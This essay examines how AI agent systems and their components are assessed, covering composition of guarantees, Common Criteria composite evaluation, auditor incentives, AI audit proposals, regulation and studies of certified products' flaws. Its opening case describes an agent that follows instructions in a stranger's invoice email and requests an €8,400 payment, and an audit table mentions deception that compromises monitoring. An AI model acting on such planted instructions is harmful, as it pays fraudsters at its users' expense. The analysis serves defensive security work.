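A stranger emails an €8,400 invoice in the name of a real supplier, with an instruction to pay into a new account. The email tool delivers it unaltered. The agent follows the instruction and requests the payment. The payment tool checks that the request came from the agent and makes a single payment of €8,400 to the stranger's account.

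Each component did what its assessment said it would do. The mistake lies in the connection between the email tool and the agent. The email tool ensures that messages arrive unaltered, but the agent's assessment assumed that trusted people wrote them. Without that assumption, nobody has shown that the agent requests only legitimate payments, which the payment tool relied on.

Testing the components in pairs could easily miss the problem. A laboratory that connects the agent to only the email tool would find that the agent cannot send money, and one that connects it to only the payment tool would have no messages from strangers to give it. Comparing the assumptions on paper would reveal the gap in a few minutes, if the suppliers publish them in a comparable form.

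It is harder to show that a two-way connection is secure. Suppose the agent writes notes into the accounting database and reads them back later. The agent guarantees that its notes contain no malicious instructions if the records it reads contain none. The database guarantees clean records if the agent writes clean notes. Each guarantee satisfies the other's assumption, but together they don't prove that the notes or records are clean, because both guarantees also hold when the notes and records contain malicious instructions.

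The usual solution is to argue step by step through time. Suppose the database starts clean, the agent cannot write a malicious note until it has read one, and the database cannot return one until the agent has written it. Then neither can be the first to fail. This reasoning works for claims that something bad never happens, but not for guarantees that something good eventually will, because two agents that each guarantee to confirm an amount after the other has done so can wait forever without violating either guarantee. The argument also fails if malicious text can enter from outside, even through a single email from a stranger.

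Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport developed a general principle for deciding when the specifications of components combine into a specification of the whole system. McLean shows that it doesn't apply to noninterference and similar properties, and *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel 2002) makes the same point about information-flow properties in general. The principle covers claims that can be checked on a single run of the system, such as "the agent never pays an unapproved account", but "a stranger can learn nothing about the accounts" is a claim about all the runs that could have produced what the stranger saw. An answer to the buyer's question about payments therefore has stronger theoretical support than an answer to its question about leaks.

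### Testing every combination

If suppliers don't state their assumptions, a company can still test the components together. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, the size of group the invoice fraud needed. In total, there are 1,048,555 possible groups of two or more.

Updates make this worse. If each of the 20 components changes once a month, on its own day, each update requires retesting 19 pairs. That makes 20 × 19 = 380 pair tests a month, which is full-time work for about nine people at half a day per test. Each component also belongs to 171 groups of three, so retesting those would take 3,420 tests a month. These figures apply only if every component can affect every other, and they leave out the different settings in which a company might run them.

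### How the Common Criteria handles layers

Smart-card manufacturers have faced a smaller version of this problem for decades. A bank card consists of a chip from one company and software from another, and the same chip goes into many different cards. In a composite evaluation, a laboratory evaluates the finished product but reuses the results from a component's earlier certification, so nobody has to examine the chip from scratch for every card.

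Common Criteria's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2012) explains that a smart card's software has to configure and activate some of the chip's protections. The evaluator therefore checks that the software developer followed the chip manufacturer's security recommendations, that the card's Security Target is consistent with the chip's, and that the combination has no exploitable vulnerability. In assume-guarantee terms, these composite tasks check whether the chip and the software meet each other's assumptions, and they are compulsory even if both components have certificates.

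To do this, the evaluator needs to know how the chip withstood attacks. The laboratory that evaluated the chip writes a report for this purpose. Under the rules in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), this report goes only to the laboratory and certification body that handle the finished product, not to the software developer.

The Common Criteria also has a lighter method for evaluating two certified products together, in which the evaluator examines only their interaction. It uses a separate scale, so buyers cannot compare its results with the usual assurance levels, and it does not cover the more capable attackers. A composite evaluation, by contrast, gives an ordinary assurance level, so a buyer can compare the card with one that a laboratory evaluated as a single product.

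Because attacks improve, the card's laboratory can reuse the chip's report only if it is at most 18 months old when the laboratory submits its results. In a stack of several layers, the oldest report sets the limit. The certification body can demand an earlier reassessment if a major new attack appears. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) describes the German and Dutch versions of the rule as a re-evaluation every 18 months. It found that about 1% of smart-card products in the Dutch scheme relied on certificates that were more than 18 months old at evaluation, compared with 19% in the French scheme and 23% in the German. Some of the apparent violations may reflect unpublished reassessments.

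An open network of agents lacks most of what makes this method work. A card has a bottom layer, while agents and tools send each other data in both directions. A company also assembles the card and pays to have the finished product evaluated, but in the invoice company, an accountant may connect a new tool without any laboratory knowing. The tool's supplier would have to give its confidential attack results to laboratories working for customers it doesn't know. Even then, 18 months is a long time for a component that changes every month. Composite evaluation might suit a supplier who sells an agent, a fixed model and a few fixed tools as one product and controls their updates.

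### What the protocols secure

A protocol could supply some of the missing guarantees for every product that uses it. The 2025 editions of the MCP specification use OAuth to authorise connections over the web. OAuth is a standard that lets one application use an account in another without the user's password. An MCP server must check that an access token is meant for it and must not forward the client's token to another service. The ban on forwarding prevents one kind of confused deputy, in which the other service cannot determine whom it is acting for.

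MCP authorisation is optional, and tools that run on the user's computer get their credentials in other ways. Implementers also decide how much access a tool needs and how to handle suspicious text in its results.

A2A requires encrypted connections in production. An agent card lists the login methods that the agent accepts, and the receiving agent must authenticate each request. The operator decides what an authenticated agent may do. A2A also lets agents cooperate without revealing their memory, tools or internal reasoning. Suppliers have good commercial reasons to keep these private, but the invoice agent then cannot check how the billing agent on the other side arrived at a message.

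A message can be unsafe to act on even when the recipient knows who sent it. For example, a legitimate supplier's billing agent can pass on a malicious instruction it read in someone else's PDF.

### Reducing the number of combinations

The figure of 190 pairs is a worst case that a company can do a lot to avoid. If it divides its 20 components into four isolated groups of five, only 40 pairs and 40 triples remain, and monthly updates require 80 pair tests instead of 380. Theory supports this approach. Mantel notes that a system whose high-level and low-level components have no physical connection satisfies most information-flow properties, so nobody has to prove them for each component.

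Least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the access it needs, removes further combinations. In the invoice system, one model could read emails without access to payments and fill in a form with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. An ordinary program would check the form against the purchase order and look up the supplier's bank account in the company's records. Combined with the rule that a second person must approve any new account, this would mean that the payment tool's security no longer depends on the agent requesting only legitimate payments. A stranger could still get the wrong invoice paid early, or a real supplier overpaid within the limits of the purchase order, but could no longer add a new account by email.

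These measures are also expensive and can block useful work. The military spent billions of dollars on computers that enforced separation between levels of secrecy, and Anderson's chapter describes how often the separation prevented useful tasks, such as searching all of an agency's secret files. Some components accumulated so many restrictions that nobody could use them, so engineers moved them into the trusted part of the system, which grew larger and harder to evaluate. Most government systems now run at a single secrecy level, with separate networks and a few specialised guards between them.

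The same could happen to a company that puts a gateway between its agents and tools. At first it has only 20 connections to test, one for each component, but the gateway will become more complicated as employees ask for exceptions. A flaw in the gateway could reopen the connections between all 190 pairs of components at once, so it needs a more thorough assessment than any other part of the system, and a new assessment whenever its rules change.

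## Who pays the assessor and how independence can be secured

A company that puts a gateway between its agents and tools needs an assessor it can trust. But under the Common Criteria, SOC 2 and the ISO/IEC standards, the supplier normally chooses and pays the assessor.

### Why sellers need a signal

Sellers know more about their products than buyers do, and this can ruin a market. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, illustrate this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". A town has 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and half are lemons worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500. At that price nobody with a good car will sell unless they have to, so almost every car left on the market is a lemon and the price falls towards $1,000.

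Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, apply the argument to AI. A company that pays for safety staff and attack testing makes the same marketing claims as a rival that does neither, so it cannot charge more. In a survey they cite of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and covers investors, but a company shopping for an invoice agent is probably no better able to assess those risks.

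Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a supplier who publishes its weaknesses gives competitors, regulators and plaintiffs a list of its faults, while a rival who stays silent avoids this exposure. The list is also unverified. A good supplier therefore wants an outsider to vouch for its security.

A certificate can separate secure suppliers from insecure ones only if it is cheaper for the secure ones to get. If the certificate is worth *V* to a supplier, and getting it costs a secure supplier *c*ₛ and an insecure one *c*ᵢ, it separates them when *c*ₛ < *V* < *c*ᵢ. Suppose *V* is 1,000,000. A secure supplier pays 200,000 for the evaluation, while an insecure one would also have to spend 1,300,000 on repairs, so only the secure supplier applies. If a laboratory passes the insecure product without repairs, both suppliers pay 200,000 and the certificate no longer distinguishes them.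 Insecure suppliers may even be keener to get the certificate, as *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2006) found with a privacy seal for websites.

### Choosing a laboratory

Now suppose that Supplier A can choose between two laboratories. The certificate is worth 1,000,000 and an evaluation costs 200,000, whether or not the agent passes. The strict laboratory would pass the agent with a probability of 60% and the lenient one with a probability of 90%. The supplier's expected gains are:

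- Strict: 0.6 × 1,000,000 − 200,000 = 400,000
- Lenient: 0.9 × 1,000,000 − 200,000 = 700,000

Even if Supplier A is honest, it may prefer the lenient laboratory because it believes that its agent is secure and that the strict laboratory is fussy.

The strict laboratory can't win the supplier's business on price. Even a free evaluation would leave the supplier with an expected 600,000, so the laboratory would have to pay the supplier 100,000 to match its competitor. It could also do so if its certificate were worth 1,500,000, but few buyers know which laboratories are strict.

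*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes the same incentive under the Common Criteria. Suppliers want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner, and laboratories with high standards complain that they lose business. Suppliers had no such choice under the Orange Book, because the US National Security Agency evaluated products itself. But Anderson and Fuloria report that suppliers needed a government sponsor to have a product evaluated, that evaluations often took two or three years, and that certified products lagged well behind the market. The move to commercial laboratories reduced these obstacles but let suppliers choose their evaluator.

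Governments license the laboratories to stop them from lowering their standards to win business, but governments have their own reasons to avoid a scandal. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long truck drivers work, were insecure. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French then wrote a Protection Profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain accepted the result rather than cast doubt on a laboratory that it had licensed itself.

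These anecdotes come from longstanding critics of the system, who do not measure how often suppliers shop for leniency. The rules make it clear enough that suppliers have an incentive to do so, but not how strong that incentive is.

### The PIN-entry device that nobody certified

Shops use PIN-entry devices to read customers' cards and take their PINs. Murdoch and colleagues examined one, the Ingenico i3300, which was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The Protection Profile for such devices required them to resist or detect equipment for tapping PINs. According to Anderson and Fuloria, tampering with a single device should have cost an attacker at least $25,000 under the profile.

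A criminal could tap the device by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a line that carried unencrypted card details and PINs. The tapping equipment would fit in a compartment at the back. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

The researchers could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the device or get the report. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government body had certified it. APACS, the British banks' trade association, ran its own scheme and called the devices it approved "Common Criteria evaluated". It kept the laboratory's name and results confidential, which made it hard for the authorities to discipline the laboratory. GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for the Common Criteria in Britain, disclaimed responsibility because the device had no certificate.

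The manufacturer's choice of laboratory does not fully explain this failure, since the banks' association sponsored the evaluations. Banks had less reason to want secure devices than might be expected, because they could often pass the cost of fraud to shops and customers by arguing that anyone whose PIN a thief had used must have been careless or complicit. Banks also cited certification as evidence in disputes, often without disclosing the reports a customer's expert would have needed. It therefore matters who loses money when the product fails, as well as who pays the assessor.

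Anderson and Fuloria note that British card fraud rose by half in the three years after the banks introduced this system, and they blame the shift in liability. Online shopping, where a thief needs no PIN, also grew in those years, so the increase is weak evidence for their explanation.

### What would change the supplier's choice

Liability can make the strict laboratory the better choice for the supplier. Suppose that 5% of products certified by the strict laboratory later cause a serious loss, compared with 20% for the lenient one, and that the supplier must pay the full loss, *L*. The expected gain is then 400,000 − 0.03*L* with the strict laboratory and 700,000 − 0.18*L* with the lenient one, so the strict laboratory is better for the supplier once *L* exceeds 2,000,000. But software contracts often limit what a supplier must pay. With a limit of 200,000, the expected gains are 394,000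 and 664,000, and the supplier again does better with the lenient laboratory.

*Accreditation* is meant to deter laboratories from leniency by threatening their licence. If leniency brings a laboratory an extra 1,000,000 in profit each year and its licence is worth 10,000,000, it will stay lenient unless the yearly chance of losing the licence exceeds 10%. Anderson and Fuloria say they know of no Common Criteria laboratory that has ever lost its licence, and so do Murdoch and colleagues. Their knowledge ends in 2012, but on that record the threat gave laboratories almost no reason to be stricter.

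*Rotation* limits how much a laboratory can earn by pleasing one client. A laboratory that expects to evaluate the same agent every year for five years risks four future fees, or 800,000, if it fails the agent in the first year. If the supplier must change laboratories every two years, the laboratory risks only one fee. But the supplier can move from one lenient laboratory to another, and each new laboratory has to learn the product from scratch.

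*Publishing failures* can give suppliers even more reason to avoid a strict laboratory. If a published failure costs the supplier 500,000 in lost sales, the expected gain falls to 200,000 with the strict laboratory but only to 650,000 with the lenient one. Publication does stop a supplier from failing quietly at one laboratory and trying another. Publishing each laboratory's record as well, including the flaws that others later find in products it passed, would be safer because buyers could then give less weight to a lenient laboratory's certificates.

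*Assignment* removes the supplier's choice of laboratory. If a scheme picks between the two laboratories at random, the supplier's expected gain is 550,000 and neither laboratory can attract customers by being lenient. A laboratory on a fixed fee could still save money by doing less work, so someone has to check its work.

Good experimental evidence supports combining assignment with *pooled funding* and checks. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to 233 of the plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Outside technical experts also rechecked a random 20% of these auditors' visits, and in the second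 year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Audits often cost less than the measurements they required, which suggests that some auditors never took those measurements. Under the new system, auditors reported much more accurately, and the plants then polluted less. 3ie, which supported the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015.

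The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to recheck than security. Two competent laboratories can attack the same agent and find different flaws, so a flaw that only the second finds doesn't prove the first was careless. A fair recheck would have to cover things that should not depend on luck, such as whether the first laboratory ran the attacks it reported and recorded the results correctly.

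Duflo and colleagues also tested doubling government inspections from two to four a year. The extra inspections led to more citations for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers think this was because any penalty was still several steps away. An independent AI assessor might likewise find more flaws without making agents safer if suppliers face no consequences for leaving them unrepaired.

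### Proposals for AI

The most detailed plan for AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of companies that develop the most capable models. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
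|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system; some internal documents | Concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the model's workings; decision records; staff interviews | Hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, logs and relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
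| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers among them. They consider the two highest levels infeasible for now. As with other assurance levels, a higher AAL means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that a company's security is very poor.

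The paper compares assessment practice in January 2026 with its goal on nine dimensions: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, scale, independence and the maturity of the field. Most assessors had only the access that any customer has, and seldom more than a few weeks to work. They usually tested a model once, although developers change their systems often, and few looked at how the company itself was run. Contracts were confidential and differed between assessments. Developers took part voluntarily, so an assessor who embarrassed one might not get to test its next model.

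Access can therefore compromise an assessor much as money does. A non-profit that takes no payment from a developer still has to please it if it needs the developer's permission to work. So the proposal would standardise the terms of access and let auditors choose their own methods. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and people moving between auditors and developers would face a waiting period. Audit firms would keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid depending on any one client. Other fields typically limit any one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because there are so few clients.

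At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Possible payers include insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers in regulated sectors, and the industry through a levy. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want progress by the end of 2026. Some of them have an interest in the outcome because they work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, or for the AI Underwriting Company, which has its own standard, AIUC-1, and a stake in AI insurance.

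The plan would help the invoice company only indirectly, because it assesses developers, not individual agents. It could show that the developer of the model inside an agent has sound security, but two agents built on the same well-audited model could still differ greatly in how often they pay fraudsters.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want AI systems in use to be certified on the basis of their effects on people. They compared existing AI governance instruments with certification in healthcare, sustainability and security, and found none that combined basic governance requirements, independent evidence of good outcomes and a signal the market could recognise. In high-stakes settings, they would require evidence of benefit as well as the absence of harm. That may make sense for a medical system, but a single mark covering both benefit and security could confuse a buyer comparing products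 on security. An agent that saved the accounts department hundreds of hours might earn the mark despite a security weakness that a slower agent did not have.

The third proposal, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), presents a prototype method with four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each group involved, a rubric for grading the system against good practice, and a template for the report. The researchers applied it to a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and to one that allocates housing assistance at a public agency. They also interviewed six experts.

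There were early signs that the method was usable, and it uncovered problems specific to each system. But the researchers who designed the method also applied it, and the other evidence was six people's opinions. To test comparability, several teams could assess the same system separately to see whether their grades match.

Kim and colleagues also define "third-party" loosely, as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include a colleague from another department, whom ISO/IEC would not count as independent of the supplier. They want assessors to help developers improve their systems throughout development. This is useful, but an assessor that later certified the system would be judging its own advice. Brundage and colleagues recall that before Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25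 million for auditing.

The British government has concentrated on the supply of assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and suggests that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI are removed. Independent assessors make up a fairly small part of this market. The government planned a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, along with an £11 million innovation fund. These measures could make assessors more competent, but suppliers would still be free to choose the most agreeable one.

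### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers check their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body, particularly if the supplier has not fully followed the official European standards. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing procedure. An agent that pays invoices probably does not count as high-risk.

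Even these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the new dates given in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a European code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must have independent external evaluations, to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. That exception could matter a great deal while assessors are scarce. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

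Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

Two California bills addressed private assessment of AI. A 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI, and that certified developers receive a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report auditors' misconduct. Neither version required developers to commission an audit.

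Legal protection for certified companies can strengthen their incentive to choose a lenient laboratory. If protection raises the value of a certificate from 1,000,000 to 1,500,000, the lenient laboratory's advantage grows from 300,000 to 450,000. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified people. A register of auditors, backed by real penalties, would reduce this danger, so combining the ideas in the two bills would work better than adopting the first bill's alone.

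### Cost, expertise, secrecy and capture

Independent assessment is expensive, especially for products that change. Twelve AAL-1 audits a year would cost a company between $3.6 million and $7.2 million. Assessing an invoice agent should cost less than auditing a leading AI developer, and assessors could examine only significant changes and leave the rest to automatic monitoring. Customers could also share the bill. If 100 companies jointly commissioned a $300,000 assessment, each would pay $3,000, and they could choose the laboratory together. But each company would rather wait for the others to pay. A large buyer can act alone, as Shell did when it agreed to push for a particular security certification in its purchases of industrial control systems.

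Qualified assessors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of the most capable AI. Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further, because many experts own shares in AI companies. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit but let them contribute if they disclose their holdings. They would also train academics and let audit firms hire specialists for particular tasks. This seems reasonable for a young field, though a lead auditor who understands less than the specialists may simply sign what they write.

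Suppliers object that auditors could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. Auditors can work on the supplier's premises or on monitored computers, and companies already accept similar arrangements when a potential buyer inspects their books. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board see the full report and the public see a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. This protects secrets but may leave customers with too little detail to compare suppliers.

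Murdoch and colleagues explain why secrecy worked better in the past. The Ware Report, the 1970 American study behind the Orange Book, assumed that one agency would both approve a computer and be responsible for its security. That agency could therefore see everything it needed. In the payment system, banks, manufacturers, shops and customers share the risk, and some of them cannot see the evidence. Companies that connect agents and tools from different suppliers are in much the same position.

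The industry or the government can also capture the assessment, bending it to its own interests. Suppliers can do this by writing the standard. Anderson and Fuloria describe American standards for high-security locks that tested resistance to picking but not to "bumping", in which a burglar inserts a specially cut key and taps it with a soft hammer. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to bump. Regulators can also hand over too much of their work to the companies they regulate. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing itself had come to certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts before two crashes killed 346 people.

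The researchers disagree about the remedy. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. It could revoke accreditation, and its board would have significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. Anderson and Fuloria think that regulating certifiers is very likely a bad idea, and that the people who bear the losses should drive certification and have several certifiers to choose from. Their examples mostly involve regulators who had the power to punish laboratories and did not use it. The Gujarat scheme is some evidence that regulation with routine rechecks can do better, but it was an experiment run with researchers' help, and an AI regulator would face richer companies and harder measurements.

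### Liability and insurance instead of certificates

If suppliers had to pay for the harm their products cause, they would have a reason to buy whatever assessments reduced it, and nobody would need to prescribe a certificate. Insurers could help, as they have before, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Anderson and Fuloria recount how in 1894 William Merrill founded Underwriters' Laboratories, which began by testing products such as fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry.

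Insurance does not remove the need for assessment. Without assessment, suppliers with the worst agents would be the most eager to buy insurance, and insured suppliers might take less care. Insurers deal with these problems by inspecting applicants and making policyholders bear part of each loss. AI risks are harder to price than fire risks because AI products are new and change quickly, and some insurers are moving to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is best suited to the ordinary risks of using AI, which would include a misdirected payment.

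Liability also has to fall on someone who can prevent the loss. European law once presumed that signatures made with certified electronic devices were valid. According to Anderson and Fuloria, this meant that a device's owner could be liable without limit for a signature somebody else had made with it. Businesses and consumers sensibly declined to buy the devices. Liability might also lead small auditors to refuse to examine the riskiest systems, because one large lawsuit could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who follow good practice, provided that victims still have somebody to sue.

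The invoice company could make suppliers liable without a new law by asking each one to promise a refund of any payment its agent sends to a fraudster. Suppose a typical loss is €50,000, and the chance of one in a year is 1% with a secure agent and 20% with an insecure one. The promise would cost the secure supplier an average of €500 a year per customer and the insecure supplier €10,000, so it meets the condition for a useful signal without laboratory testing. The contract would have to specify who pays when the agent's supplier blames the model and the model's developer blames a tool. The supplier must also be able to afford the refunds. If it has 1,000 customers and one malicious invoice works on all of them, it could owe €50 million in a week, so the buyer should ask which insurer would cover the refunds.

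## What the record of certified products shows

An insurer deciding whether to cover such refunds will want to know how certified products have performed. The Common Criteria has the best public record of this, with more than 25 years of certificates that researchers can compare with lists of known flaws.

### Matching certificates to flaws

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) make that comparison with a program they wrote to collect the public documents for every Common Criteria certificate. At the time of their analysis, 1,631 certificates were active and 3,725 were archived. The program looks for each product in the National Vulnerability Database, an American government catalogue that describes known flaws and lists the products and versions each one affects.

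The certificates and the database share no identifier, so the program has to match names. For example, a certificate might list a firewall as "Acme SecureGate 5.1.2 with Management Console", while the database lists it as "SecureGate 5.1". The program accepts a match only if the manufacturer is the same, the main version numbers agree and the names are similar enough. To measure similarity, it puts the words in the same order and counts the characters it would have to insert or delete to turn one name into the other. Two of the researchers checked the matches for a random sample of 100 certificates and found that 89% were correct.

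The program found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (about 5%) and 274 of the archived ones (about 7%). It could find vulnerabilities only for the 684 certificates (13%) for which it found a database record, so the researchers treat these counts as a lower bound.

That is probably right, but two errors have the opposite effect. About a tenth of the matches are wrong, and the program counts flaws in parts of a product outside the assessment boundary. For example, one network camera was certified on the assumption that no attacker could connect a device to its local network. The database would count a flaw in the camera's network interface against it, even though the flaw would not contradict the certificate.

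About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification, so a laboratory could have found them only through its own testing. The other 41% were already public at certification. Some manufacturers had probably fixed them by then, but the public documents do not show which patches a certified product contains.

Certified products also had much the same kinds of flaws as other software. The most common was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data. An earlier study listed the eight most common types of flaw in open-source projects, and all eight were among the top fifteen in certified products. Certification has evidently not eliminated any of these mistakes, though it may have made them rarer.

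### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues then asked whether products with higher Evaluation Assurance Levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the products on two measures. It ranges from −1, when the orders are opposite, to 1, when they are identical.

The level had no significant correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (ρ = −0.02). Its correlation with their average severity was significant and negative (ρ = −0.28), so flaws in products with higher levels tended to be less serious. The level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity ranks, although Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship strong. The depth of the laboratory's vulnerability analysis had a slightly stronger correlation with average severity (ρ = −0.34).

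These correlations do not account for product type. Manufacturers of some kinds of product seek high levels more often than others, and those products may have less severe flaws for reasons unrelated to the evaluation. Average severity can be calculated only for products with at least one known flaw, so that result excludes most of the certificates.

Vulnerability counts partly reflect how hard people have looked for flaws. Thousands of researchers and criminals examine a popular router, while a specialised device used in a few government offices may not be examined again after its evaluation. The device may be easier to break into even if it has no known flaws and the router has twelve.

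Smart cards are the extreme case, as the program found only two distinct vulnerabilities for them, affecting 23 certificates. Janovsky and colleagues left them out of the statistics because the smart-card industry does not use the public database as its main way of reporting flaws. Including them would have made high assurance levels look far more effective, because smart cards are a large group of highly certified products with almost no recorded flaws.

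Another result in the study fits this explanation. The Common Criteria grades manufacturers' procedures for receiving reports of flaws and correcting them, and products with higher grades had slightly more known vulnerabilities (ρ = 0.06). The researchers tested only for negative correlations and do not present this as a finding, but their p-value of 0.994 implies that a test for a positive correlation would have been significant at their threshold. A manufacturer that makes it easy to report flaws may receive more reports.

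### Slow repairs

Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 updates that manufacturers had made under the Common Criteria's maintenance arrangement, all for products with flaws that had become public since certification. One manufacturer left the vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Another took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public beforehand. Several others argued that a flaw lay outside the assessment boundary and gave their reasons only in a confidential document.

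The researchers chose these cases as the most troubling, so they are not typical. A certificate's end date gives buyers little warning of a known flaw. Of 43 certificates valid for less than a year, only two belonged to products with a known vulnerability, and the researchers suspect that manufacturers usually withdraw certificates early for other reasons.

### How ROCA spread

ROCA, the flaw in key generation that researchers found in deeply evaluated chips, affected many more products than the chips. The flaw was in version 1.02.013 of RSALib, a library that Infineon supplied with its security chips. The library generated keys with a recognisable pattern that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. Other companies had built identity cards, passports and signature cards on those chips, and many of these products had their own certificates.

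After the researchers told Infineon about the flaw in 2017, news of it spread slowly through the supply chain. On 20 June, an affected Austrian provider sent a memo to all EU member states. The memo named two vulnerable card products and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library, but it named only the card platform's manufacturer, not Infineon. Estonia's government did not learn that its identity cards were vulnerable until the beginning of September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online.

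Janovsky and colleagues tested whether certificates could have helped. They started with the two products in the memo, followed references to two certified chips, and from those reached more than a hundred other certificates. The certificate for Estonia's card was not among them, because the card used a different chip with the same library. To find it, an expert had to notice that the memo was really about the library and start again from every chip that contained it.

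The official database entry was also misleading. It gave the exact library version but listed mostly laptops with an affected chip, even though most of Infineon's smart cards were vulnerable too.

In their later study, *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues mapped these connections across the Common Criteria. They searched the documents of 5,394 certified products for the certificate numbers of other products and found 2,712 references. Some pointed to a component inside the product and others to an earlier version of the product. They labelled 400 references by hand and trained a program to classify the rest using the surrounding sentences, with an error rate of about 10%.

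About 62% of smart cards and similar devices reused a certified component, compared with under 3% of other products. Of all certified products, a chip with the ROCA flaw had the most others depending on it, with 77 doing so directly or through another component. In November 2023, 23% of active smart-card certificates depended on ten chips.

A reference does not prove that a flaw spreads, because a card may never use the faulty function. The researchers took the most widely used component from each of 14 groups of connected products and checked 245 references to it by hand. In 69% of them, the product making the reference contained the whole component, so a serious flaw in the component would probably have affected the product too. They left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check.

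Combining two sound components can also create a flaw. Minerva, a set of vulnerabilities that let attackers recover signature keys by timing a device's calculations, affected the certified smart card Athena IDProtect. The card used a certified cryptographic toolbox with a secure set of functions and a faster set. The toolbox's Security Target stated that the fast functions had no protection against certain attacks that measure the device's power consumption. The researchers who discovered Minerva think the card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake. If so, this is the kind of mismatch between a component's assumptions and its use that a composite evaluation is supposed to catch. *sec-certs* found 32 more certificates that refer to vulnerable versions of the toolbox.

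Old components also stay in use. Other products still depended on 268 products when the certificates of those 268 were archived, and active products continued to depend on them for more than a year on average. Eight certificates for versions of a German healthcare network device refer to an archived smart card, and the latest of them were issued almost three years after the card's certificate was archived. The researchers could not tell whether the laboratory had overlooked this or the manufacturer had failed to update its documents.

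The map is much less useful outside smart cards. An operating system contains far more code than a smart card and relies on many components, but few of them have certificates, so nobody can trace the rest this way. The same would be true of the invoice agent. If someone found a flaw in a library that both suppliers' agents use, the buyer could not learn from either supplier's certificates that both agents were affected.

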